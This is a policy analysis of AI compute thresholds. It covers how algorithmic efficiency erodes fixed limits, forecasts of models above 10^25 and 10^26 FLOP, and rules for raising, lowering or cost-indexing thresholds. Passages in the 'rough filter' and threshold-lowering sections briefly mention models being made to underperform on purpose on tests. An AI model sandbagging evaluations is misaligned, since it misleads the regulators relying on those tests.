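Suppose that 10^25 operations gives exactly the capability that worries legislators on the day the law takes effect. Later developers need less compute for the same capability:

| Years later | At 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The last figure is below 10^23, which the European Commission uses as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A developer whose model is below that level might not owe even the basic documentation and copyright duties that apply to all general-purpose models. The compute requirement falls below 10^23 after about two years and seven months if efficiency improves 6× a year, or a little over four years if it improves 3× a year.

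The cost falls even more. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. If hardware improves by 1.3× a year, the same run costs $6.3 million three years later. Matching the original run's capability by then costs about $230,000 in the 3× case and $29,000 in the 6× case.

A developer can also use the better methods to build a stronger model without crossing the threshold. After three years of efficiency gains at 3× a year, a model trained with just under 10^25 operations is about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 operations was at the start. It matches the original capability of a model trained with 10^26 operations, the American threshold, after about two years and one month.

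The table leaves out the 60× case, which isn't credible over several years. It would cut the requirement to 4.6 × 10^19 operations, and newer architectures save much less compute in runs that small.

### Capable models below the threshold

Real models give a rough check on this arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

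6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold. Two of Alibaba's open models are also below it:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Compared with GPT-4 | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 2.7 times less | 1.9× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.4 times less | 2.8× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 7 × 10^23 | 30 times less | 4.9× |

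All three did about as well as the original GPT-4 or better on most standard tests, although small models tend to answer fewer factual questions correctly. The rates are probably too low, because the newer models often beat GPT-4 and their developers weren't trying to match it with as little compute as possible. Even so, the rates are much closer to 3× or 6× than to 60×. At 60× a year, matching GPT-4 would have taken only 3.5 × 10^21 operations by April 2025, about 1/200 of what Qwen3-30B-A3B used.

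The rate depends heavily on which models are compared, though. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates from test scores that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which implies a rate of about 52× a year. Estimates made this way are typically wrong by a factor of 2.2, and an error of that size would lower the rate to 15× or raise it to 190×.

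DeepSeek-V3 is a more serious problem for the EU AI Act than Qwen3-30B-A3B. Matching GPT-4 was no longer remarkable by April 2025, so a law aimed at the most advanced models could reasonably exclude a small model like Qwen3-30B-A3B that did so. But DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best ordinary chat models when it came out, which made it the kind of model the Act describes, and the presumption of high-impact capabilities still didn't apply to it.

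Epoch AI's own checks show a similar mismatch. When Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores alone, it put Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, almost twice the true figure. Judged by its test scores, the model appears to belong above the threshold.

### How many models cross the threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, up to about the middle of 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports four at the end of 2023 and 24 a year later. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The list also includes a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco at 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold of 10^25, as Grok-3 is, with about a fortieth of Grok-3's compute.

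The count is uncertain. Epoch AI describes only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and it can't confidently rule out another 22 models. Regulators don't have much better information. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

To forecast the count, Kumar and Manning start with all the computing used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1× a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models ten times smaller together received roughly a tenth of the compute, and the forecast assumes that this continues. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's total. The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations, with 90% intervals in brackets.

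| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of new models above 10^25 rises every year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. A rough calculation explains why. If models ten times smaller get a tenth of the compute between them, there must be about as many of them as there are large ones. The forecast has around 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, so there should be about 15 more in the next tenfold band down, and so on:

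new models above T each year ≈ 15 × log₁₀(F ÷ T)

F is the size of the largest run. With Grok-3 as the largest run of 2025, the formula gives 25 new models, close to the forecast's 22. If F grows by 4.1× a year, the number of new models per year rises by 15 × log₁₀(4.1), or about nine, each year. Hardware improving at 1.3× a year accounts for fewer than two of those nine.

Epoch AI made its own forecast in May 2025, counting only models notable for their cost, influence or performance. It expects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but Epoch AI's forecast then reaches 80 models about a year before theirs does. Different hardware assumptions can't explain much of this gap, since Epoch AI found that its results were insensitive to hardware efficiency.

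Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023. This gives the forecast only limited support, because they fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023. Their estimate of 23 models for 2024, when the actual count was 24, is better evidence, although they set that year's largest run to its known size.

The number of models also differs from the number the EU will have to supervise. Some Chinese models will never go on sale in Europe, and Kumar and Manning are unsure whether video generators count as general-purpose. But companies that substantially modify someone else's model may have their own duties, which would increase the number the EU supervises.

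Neither forecast includes algorithmic progress. If more developers train as efficiently as DeepSeek, some who would have crossed 10^25 FLOP may not need to. But developers can also use the compute they save to train a better model, and the largest ones generally have.

### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe these two uses of efficiency with a simple model. A developer's money buys operations, and the operations produce a level of performance:

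performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, with two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, and the performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance. To illustrate the access effect, Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

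Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on computing for a training run and a follower spends $5 million. At $2 an hour for an H100, the leader gets 7.2 × 10^26 operations, 72 times the European threshold of 10^25. The follower gets 3.6 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold. If methods improve by 6× a year and hardware by 1.3×, the follower can match the leader's original model on the same $5 million budget after about two years and seven months, using about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is still below the threshold. If methods improve by 3× a year instead, catching up takes almost four years, and by then cheaper hardware has raised the follower's training run to 10^25 operations.

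If the leader still spends $1 billion, its effective compute also grows 200-fold in the two years and seven months, so its relative lead stays the same. In practice the lead may grow, because the biggest developers have raised their spending faster than everyone else and keep some of their methods secret.

Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of large investors and to spread later. A fixed threshold works well for the first appearance, since the leader's compute is far above it, but poorly for the spread, because followers can reproduce the same capability with less compute. The threshold still provides some warning, as long as someone evaluates the leader's model and acts on the results before the followers catch up.

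Leaders could use that time and their better models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. A leader also loses that time if it publishes its model's parameters, since followers then don't have to train their own.

### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

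Everything so far assumes that training compute largely determines what a model can do. This is less true of reasoning models, whose results depend partly on how much reasoning they do for each answer. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to produce a token, so a 500-token answer takes about 3.7 × 10^13. A reasoning model of the same size that writes 50,000 tokens uses 100 times as many operations, none of which count as training compute.

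*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computing at run time threatens the whole approach, because it could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. But performance eventually levels off, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might not make good use of most of it. A threshold that included run-time computing would also be hard to apply, since the total would depend on how people used the model.

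The effect is already visible in Epoch AI's list of models. The list places OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP but gives no figures for them, because the computing they use at run time makes their test scores a poor guide to training compute. Smaller models in the same family, including o3-mini, are probably below the threshold. Yet o3-mini is much better at competition mathematics than GPT-4o, which is above it.

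Developers teach models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The EU AI Act counts the operations used in this training the same way as those used in pre-training, but their effects differ. Reinforcement learning works best on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and improves general knowledge less. Two models trained with the same total number of operations can therefore have different abilities.

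Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that the evidence linking compute to performance comes from pre-training, and that later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The largest increase they knew of for a language model was about 14%. Their recommendation made sense in 2024, but it is harder to defend now that reinforcement learning is a major stage of training. A model could be below the threshold on their count and above it on the Act's.

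They also doubted that improvements after pre-training would let a model skip several generations. They estimated the gains as equivalent to a 5× to 20× increase in training compute, and the roughly tenfold gain from the first reasoning models is within that range. But a tenfold gain equals the gap between the European and American thresholds, and it would use up the roughly tenfold safety margin that Heim and Koessler suggested regulators might add for such improvements.

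### Is a rough filter good enough?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and expects them to fail. None of the policies justifies choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so it is hard to tell whether any number is right. Because the relationship between compute and performance changes quickly, even a well-chosen number will soon be wrong.

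Much of her evidence consists of small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) gives the same examples in a primer for policymakers. (Hooker led Cohere's research lab at the time, and the company developed Aya.)

These examples are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because the numbers in the model names are parameter counts, not training operations. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but it was trained on much less text (3.5 trillion tokens against 15 trillion), so it took only about five times as much compute. BLOOM was trained on so little text that it took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, roughly half as many as Llama-3 8B. The comparisons show that parameter counts are a bad basis for regulation. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 are better evidence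 for Hooker's argument about compute.

She also objected that no deployed model met the American threshold and that only a handful would meet the European one. That was true in mid-2024, but Grok-3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, and by the middle of that year 33 models were above 10^25. This weakens the complaint that the thresholds don't apply to anything, but it supports her broader point that a fixed number soon goes out of date.

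In reply, Heim and Koessler say that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but none of these links is exact. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they would therefore use a threshold only to select models for a closer look, and would base the precautions on tests of what each model can do. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a threshold this way. It requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, although having many users doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

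Compute also suits this limited job because it is hard to game. A developer can make a capable model deliberately underperform on a test, but cutting compute without better methods produces a worse model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear above the threshold first.

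Letting developers argue that a model poses no systemic risk is a good answer to the problem of a threshold that covers too many models. The developer of an unremarkable model above the threshold still has to notify the Commission and evaluate the model before making that argument. This is a nuisance for the developer, and with 165 models it would be a lot of work for the regulator, but it doesn't make anyone less safe.

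Using the threshold as a first filter works much less well for capable models that fall below it, because they are never examined more closely. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* notes that startups, universities and most Chinese companies have the strongest reasons to economise on compute, so such models are most likely to come from them. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which leaves time to adjust the threshold. But at an efficiency gain of 6× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 36 in two years.

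The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 is a partial safeguard. Heim and Koessler find it unclear what would make such a model "equivalent" to the most advanced ones. The Commission would also have to find out about the model, and a developer who stays below the threshold has little reason to report it.

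## Should a threshold be raised, lowered or tied to cost?

Regulators can revise a threshold as technology changes. Better methods are a reason to lower it, while growing budgets and cheaper chips are a reason to raise it. The right direction depends on whether the threshold should hold constant the capability of the models it covers, their position relative to the leading models, or the cost of crossing it.

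Each aim has its own formula. As in the last section, A is algorithmic efficiency, F is the size of the largest training run and H is the number of operations a dollar buys. T₀ is the threshold in the first year, and F₀ is the size of the largest training run that year.

constant capability: T = T₀ ÷ A

leading models only: T = T₀ × F ÷ F₀

constant cost: T = dollar limit × H

Every rule in the table starts at 10^25 operations. The table assumes the largest run grows 4.6× a year and price-performance improves 1.3× a year from a base of $2 an hour for an H100. The last column gives the effective compute of the most capable model below the threshold after three years, as a multiple of the starting value. It assumes methods improve 3× a year, except in the second row.

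| Rule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Cost of crossing after 3 years | Exempt capability after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant capability (methods 3× a year) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $230,000 | 1× |
| Constant capability (methods 6× a year) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | $29,000 | 1× |
| No change | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | $6.3 million | 27× |
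| Constant cost | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | $14 million | 59× |
| Leading models only | 4.6 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^26 | $615 million | 2,600× |

If methods improve 3× a year, then after three years the rule that follows the leaders gives a threshold 2,600 times as high as the rule that holds capability constant. So the choice of rule matters far more than whether a law starts at 10^25 or 10^26.

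### Lowering the threshold to hold capability constant

The case for lowering is clearest when nobody may exceed the threshold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what governments would need if they ever decided to stop the development of dangerous AI. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours such a halt. In his plan, states would ban training above a set number of operations, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory onwards, and verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

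The plan concentrates on training because a dangerous model is hard to contain once it exists. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and no state could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. If even one such model is trained under the ceiling, the ceiling has failed, perhaps permanently. Barnett therefore argues that the ceiling has to come down when better methods make it possible to train a dangerous model below it. He cites the same range of 3× to 60× a year for how fast methods might improve.

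Lowering the legal limit is the easy part. Inspectors also have to find the clusters that could break it, and those clusters keep getting smaller. At the sustained speed assumed earlier, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year:

chips needed to reach the ceiling in a year = ceiling ÷ (1.3 × 10^22)

For a ceiling of 10^25, that is about 800 chips. Three years later, it is about 30 chips if methods improve 3× a year, and four if they improve 6× a year. A single H100 would be enough after about six years in the first case and less than four in the second. These estimates ignore the memory a model needs, which might rule out the smallest clusters, and faster chips, which would reduce the number needed. Barnett thinks this kind of governance would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Techniques for spreading one training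 run over many small sites would make the problem worse, since each site might be too small to attract inspectors.

The alternative is to slow A itself. Barnett expects that a halt lasting more than a few months would require limits on research, ideally only on research that makes AI more capable in general. Governments might track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, which makes tracking easier, but they could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Tracking them would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

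These costs are enormous, and Barnett argues for bearing them only where a government wants a very high degree of assurance that nobody is training a dangerous model. He accepts that such close monitoring is less useful for a regime that relies on liability or company reports. A reporting law can still be useful if its threshold misses a model.

Even a law aimed at a fixed danger may not need to lower its threshold by the full amount. Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. Society may also get better at coping with a given ability. Let S be the effective compute that society can safely leave unexamined, relative to the first year:

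constant risk: T = T₀ × S ÷ A

If A triples every year and S doubles, the threshold needs to fall by only a third a year, to 3.0 × 10^24 after three years. If S grows faster than A, the threshold should rise. But nobody knows how to measure S, and it could shrink if malicious users become more numerous or more skilled.

A falling threshold also catches old models. By the third year, the threshold in the table's first row would be low enough to cover even BLOOM, from 2022. The legislature could avoid this by judging each model by the methods of its own time:

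a model is covered if A in the year of training × training compute > T₀

An old model would then stay exempt, while a new one with the same compute would be covered. The Joint Research Centre study discussed below mentions a development-date requirement for this purpose but raises the concern that it would complicate the law.

A lower threshold would also cover many more new models. Kumar and Manning count four models above 10^25 by the end of 2023, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. By the rough formula from the last section, lowering the threshold 27-fold adds 15 × log₁₀(27), or about 21, new models a year. The true increase would be larger, because their data include only notable models and omit many small ones.

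The biggest practical obstacle is estimating A, the yearly efficiency gain. A regulator who assumes 3× a year when the true rate is 6× ends up with a threshold eight times too high after three years. The opposite mistake makes it eight times too low. Companies keep some of their best methods secret, so an estimate based on openly described models could easily be too low.

Heim and Koessler advise regulators, for now, against measuring each model's effective compute as an alternative to changing the threshold. Regulators would have to agree on a test that defines equal performance and on the stage of training at which to apply it. They could apply it only after training, and developers could deliberately score badly on it. Publishing the results might also reveal how good a developer's methods are. Heim and Koessler think the measure is more useful inside companies, which know their own methods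 and can use it to decide when to run safety tests.

A legislature could instead write into the law that the threshold falls by a fixed factor each year, such as three. Developers would know the threshold years ahead and couldn't influence it, but it would be based on the legislature's guess about progress rather than on actual progress.

### Raising the threshold to follow the leaders

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed study of how to adjust the EU threshold. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published it, but the recommendations are those of its four authors, one of whom is also Heim. They recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. They would raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 immediately, because the lower figure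 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

The main reason to raise the threshold is that regulators have limited capacity. A thorough evaluation takes scarce experts and a lot of time, and the number of models above 10^25 is hard to predict. The study's projections for August 2025 to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models. Regulators who have to examine every model may not examine any of them properly. A small team also learns most by studying the most advanced models, where new dangers tend to appear first.

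Raising the threshold to 10^26 would keep the number of new models above it between 10 and 20 only briefly. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 7 such models in 2025, 17 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028, so only 2026 falls within that range. Erben and colleagues therefore expect regular increases in the threshold in line with training compute, which they say grows four- to fivefold a year. A regulator that reviews the threshold every six months has to allow for compute to double between reviews.

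A frontier-relative threshold makes these increases automatic. The usual proposal is a tenth of the largest known training run, and Kumar and Manning forecast how many new models various fractions would cover each year:

| Threshold | Median forecast, 2025–2028 | Widest 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| About 1/3 of the largest run | 6–8 models a year | 2–17 |
| 1/10 of the largest run | 14–16 | 6–35 |
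| About 1/32 of the largest run | 20–24 | 11–55 |

The medians hardly change from year to year because the threshold and the largest run grow together. Actual counts have varied more, with 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest in the years 2020 to 2023. For 2024, when the largest model was no bigger than the previous year's, the forecast gives a median of 31. When the largest model doesn't grow, more models come within a factor of ten of it, and the rule covers them too.

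Under this rule, a single new model can also raise the threshold sharply. At the end of 2024, the largest run in Kumar and Manning's data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so a one-tenth threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. When Grok-3 appeared early in 2025, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25 and would no longer have covered GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, although those models had not changed. Even the earlier threshold would have missed DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24. A threshold at 1/32 of the largest run would have covered DeepSeek-V3 at that point, but it would also have covered more models than Erben and colleagues want.

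xAI's training run would thus have decided the legal position of everyone else's models, on the strength of an outside estimate. If the estimate were twice the true figure, the threshold would be twice as high as intended. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies might time or shape their disclosures to move the threshold. A company that announces a huge run raises the threshold for its own cheaper models, and one that keeps a huge run secret keeps it low for its competitors. Exaggeration is the more dangerous of the two, because it exempts models that the law should cover. A secret run merely means that the regulator looks at more models than it intended.

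Better checks would reduce the problem. The study recommends that developers report compute in two ways, once from the number, speed and running time of their chips, and once from the number of parameters and training tokens. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula based on parameters and tokens came within about 6% of a more detailed calculation. These checks help only with runs that developers declare.

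The threshold could also follow the general growth trend in training compute instead of the largest run. No company could then shift the threshold much on its own, but the trend might not continue. If the threshold starts at a tenth of the largest run and rises 4.6× a year, while the largest run grows only 2× a year, the threshold will be more than half the size of the largest run after two years and will cover very few models.

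Developers also need notice of changes to the threshold. They start planning the computing equipment 3 to 12 months before training, which typically takes another 2 to 6 months. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of each period. Erben and colleagues would publish a projected range in advance. Guessing wrong about a rising threshold usually does developers little harm, because they find that their model is exempt, but a falling threshold may give them new duties halfway through training.

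Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with formal reviews twice a year, rather than a purely automatic rule. Heim and Koessler want regulators to check at least every couple of months whether a change is needed, and would let them override even an automatic threshold. Relying more on judgement makes thresholds less predictable. That is reasonable while the measurements are so poor, although lobbying can influence an expert body more easily than a formula.

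Erben and colleagues also assume that training compute is growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, while admitting that the measurements are uncertain. That is true if efficiency improves 3× a year but false at the middle estimate of 6×. They describe faster efficiency gains as one of two developments that could undermine their approach. (The other is that developers stop training bigger models and improve old ones cheaply instead.)

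The overall rate of efficiency gains is less important for a rule that only ranks models. If everyone's methods improve equally, the biggest training runs still produce the best models, whether the rate is 3× or 60×. The ranking fails when some developers are much more efficient than others, as DeepSeek was. The study suggests that regulators pay for their own experiments to find out how efficiency is changing, training models with and without particular improvements.

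### Tying the threshold to cost

A cost-indexed threshold limits the burden on small developers. If compliance costs $1 million, it adds about 7% to the cost of a $14 million training run, but 16% three years later, when the same run costs $6.3 million. Keeping the threshold at $14 million would hold the added cost to about 7% or less for every developer it covers.

Cheaper hardware is a weak safety argument for raising the threshold, though, since it doesn't change what a given amount of compute can do. As Heim and Koessler point out, a regulator who raises the threshold for this reason saves developers and officials some work but accepts more risk.

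California's SB 1047, with its double test of 10^26 operations and $100 million, is the best-known attempt to write cost into a threshold. The text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), valued the computing at average cloud prices when training began. Passing both tests means exceeding whichever is higher:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million × H)

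The two tests set the same threshold when a dollar buys 10^18 operations, which for an H100 at the sustained speed assumed earlier means a rent of $1.44 an hour. Above that rent, the operations test determines which models are covered. Below it, the cost test does, and the effective compute threshold rises with H, doubling about every 2.6 years if H grows 1.3× a year.

The next table starts at $2 an hour. Its last two columns show how capable an exempt model can be, relative to the start, if methods improve 3× a year.

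| Years later | Cost of 10^26 operations | Effective threshold | Exempt capability, double test | Exempt capability, 10^26 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | 10^26 | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | $107 million | 10^26 | 3× | 3× |
| 2 | $82 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | 11× | 9× |
| 3 | $63 million | 1.6 × 10^26 | 43× | 27× |
| 4 | $49 million | 2.1 × 10^26 | 167× | 81× |

After about 15 months, the cost test determines which models are exempt. From then on, the capability of the best exempt model grows by A × H, or 3.9× a year, instead of by A alone, or 3× a year. Whenever computing gets cheaper, a dollar threshold therefore lets exempt models improve faster than a fixed number of operations would. The bill also raised the dollar amounts each year with consumer prices, which would have let exempt models improve slightly faster still. At 3% inflation, $100 million becomes $109 million after three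 years.

In 2026, computing got more expensive instead. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, coverage would still have depended on the operations test. If the 1.3× trend resumed from there, it would depend on the cost test after about two and a half years. A threshold based on cost alone would have fallen, measured in operations, as rents rose, so a shortage of chips would have brought more models under the law without making any of them more dangerous. At $1.70 an hour in October 2025, $100 million bought about 8.5 × 10^25 operations, but a year later it bought only 5.3 × 10^25.

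The bill's two tests for fine-tuned models (3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million) are equivalent when rent is $0.48 an hour. Rent that starts at $2 and follows the 1.3× trend would take more than five years to fall that far, so the operations test would have decided most fine-tuning cases for much longer.

SB 1047 would also have let a state agency revise the operations figures every year from 2027, to keep up with technology and with models that posed a significant risk. But the legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the agency could not have changed the dollar amounts. This would have limited the effect of lowering the threshold. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a new model could match one that originally took 10^26 operations using only 3.7 × 10^24, at a cost of about $2.3 million. The agency could have lowered the operations figure that far, but the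 new model would still have been exempt because it cost less than $100 million.

The bill's supporters saw that exemption as a strength. Their campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, stresses that only the makers of the most expensive models would have duties and that most startups would have few or none. Because of the cost test, no later regulation could extend the law to a cheap model, even a dangerous one, unless the legislature amended the law.

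Cost is also hard to define precisely. According to the text in AGORA, the developer had to make a reasonable assessment using average market prices, so a company with its own data center could not use its low internal costs to stay under the threshold. But the advertised and transaction rates for October 2026 differ by 29%, so a developer near the threshold could pick the lower one and call it reasonable.

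The cost of a training run also depends heavily on how well the developer uses its chips. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of a chip's peak speed. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs $278 million at 20% and $93 million at 60%. The most skilled developer could therefore be exempt while a less skilled one is covered for training the same model with the same number of operations. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can nearly halve the cost again. The bill based the price on average cloud rates but did not specify an average level of chip use. A standard conversion from operations to dollars, published by the regulator each year, would have closed this gap and made the threshold easier to predict.

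A cost-indexed threshold has the advantage that the regulator can adjust it without knowing about secret training runs. To do so, the regulator needs only rental prices, which are public and which one developer can hardly influence. As under any of these rules, it still needs each developer's own figures to know whether that developer has crossed the threshold.

### When the aims conflict

The cost of a rising threshold becomes clearer if we follow one model. Suppose a leader trains it with ten times the threshold, and testing shows that it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Followers can reproduce it with less compute each year. The time until they can do so without crossing the threshold is:

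years = log(10) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed × yearly rise in threshold)

| Rule | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 25 months | 15 months |
| Constant cost (rises 1.3× a year) | 20 months | 13 months |
| Leading models only (rises 4.6× a year) | 11 months | 8 months |

If the threshold rises with the compute used to train leading models, new models with a dangerous ability can escape examination within a year of the ability's first appearance. Erben and colleagues recognize that abilities spread this way, but they would use other means to deal with it and lower the threshold only as a last resort, partly because the EU can designate individual models below it. Individual designation makes sense for a few conspicuous models, but it works poorly if dozens of small developers can reproduce the ability.

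The case for raising the threshold is stronger when testing finds nothing alarming. Erben and colleagues would treat repeated findings of low risk as a sign that the threshold is too low, and Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as regulators learn which models are safe. Neither argument supports raising the threshold so high that it no longer covers a model that has turned out to be dangerous.

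A law could combine the two rules. Let D be the training compute of the first model in which evaluators find a specified dangerous ability, and let A be algorithmic efficiency relative to the year of that model:

T = the smaller of (F ÷ 10) and (D ÷ A)

Until evaluators find such a model, only the first term applies and the threshold rises with the leaders. Suppose they find the ability in the largest model, at 10^27 operations. The threshold is then 10^26. If methods improve 3× a year, it keeps rising for about 11 months, peaks at about 3.8 × 10^26, and then falls threefold a year. Regulators would have those 11 months to prepare for more models, though some of that work would be wasted if defences improved enough to make the ability harmless. They would still have to estimate A, but only after someone had found a danger worth tracking.

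## How have governments kept compute limits up to date?

The United States raised its limits on computer exports six times between 1996 and 2002. The European Union agreed on its threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023 and hasn't changed it since, although the law requires the European Commission to keep it current. California's legislature has written two update clauses. One was in SB 1047, which never became law, and the other takes effect in January 2027. An American rule of January 2025 would have adjusted automatically, but the government withdrew it before anyone had to comply.

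### Computer exports, 1996 to 2002

American officials worried that powerful computers would help other countries design nuclear weapons, break codes and plan military operations. Exporters therefore needed a licence to sell machines above a certain speed to certain countries. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which is a rate like FLOP/s rather than a total.

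From January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 could buy almost anything, and countries in tier 4 practically nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. For these countries the limit at first depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian:

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
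|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7× a year, and the military limit rose 95-fold, or about 2.1× a year. If computers had doubled in speed every 18 months, a limit that kept pace would have risen 16-fold over the same period. The government left the limits unchanged for three and a half years, then raised them five times in 30 months.

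The usual argument for raising a limit was that nobody could control machines already on sale everywhere, so requiring licences for ordinary business servers would reduce American manufacturers' sales without keeping the servers from anyone. The US Department of Commerce's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) records that industry had "repeatedly urged" the government to take performance gains into account.

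#### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed these decisions repeatedly, mostly in reports with the main title *Export Controls*. It complained that the government couldn't explain why a particular number was safe, but it rarely objected to a higher limit in itself.

GAO (1998) examined the basis for the 1996 policy, a key element of which was a Stanford University study of which computers foreign buyers could get elsewhere. GAO found significant limitations in the study, which offered little evidence that the computers were beyond control and didn't assess what countries of concern could do with them. A companion report, also titled *Export Controls*, found that the government had worked out which performance levels mattered for nuclear weapons but not for any other military use.

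By 2000 the government was justifying increases by saying that computers had become "widely available" and "uncontrollable". GAO told Congress that it could not assess this claim because neither term was clearly defined or appeared in law or regulation. Without a clear definition, officials could call almost any commercial computer widely available.

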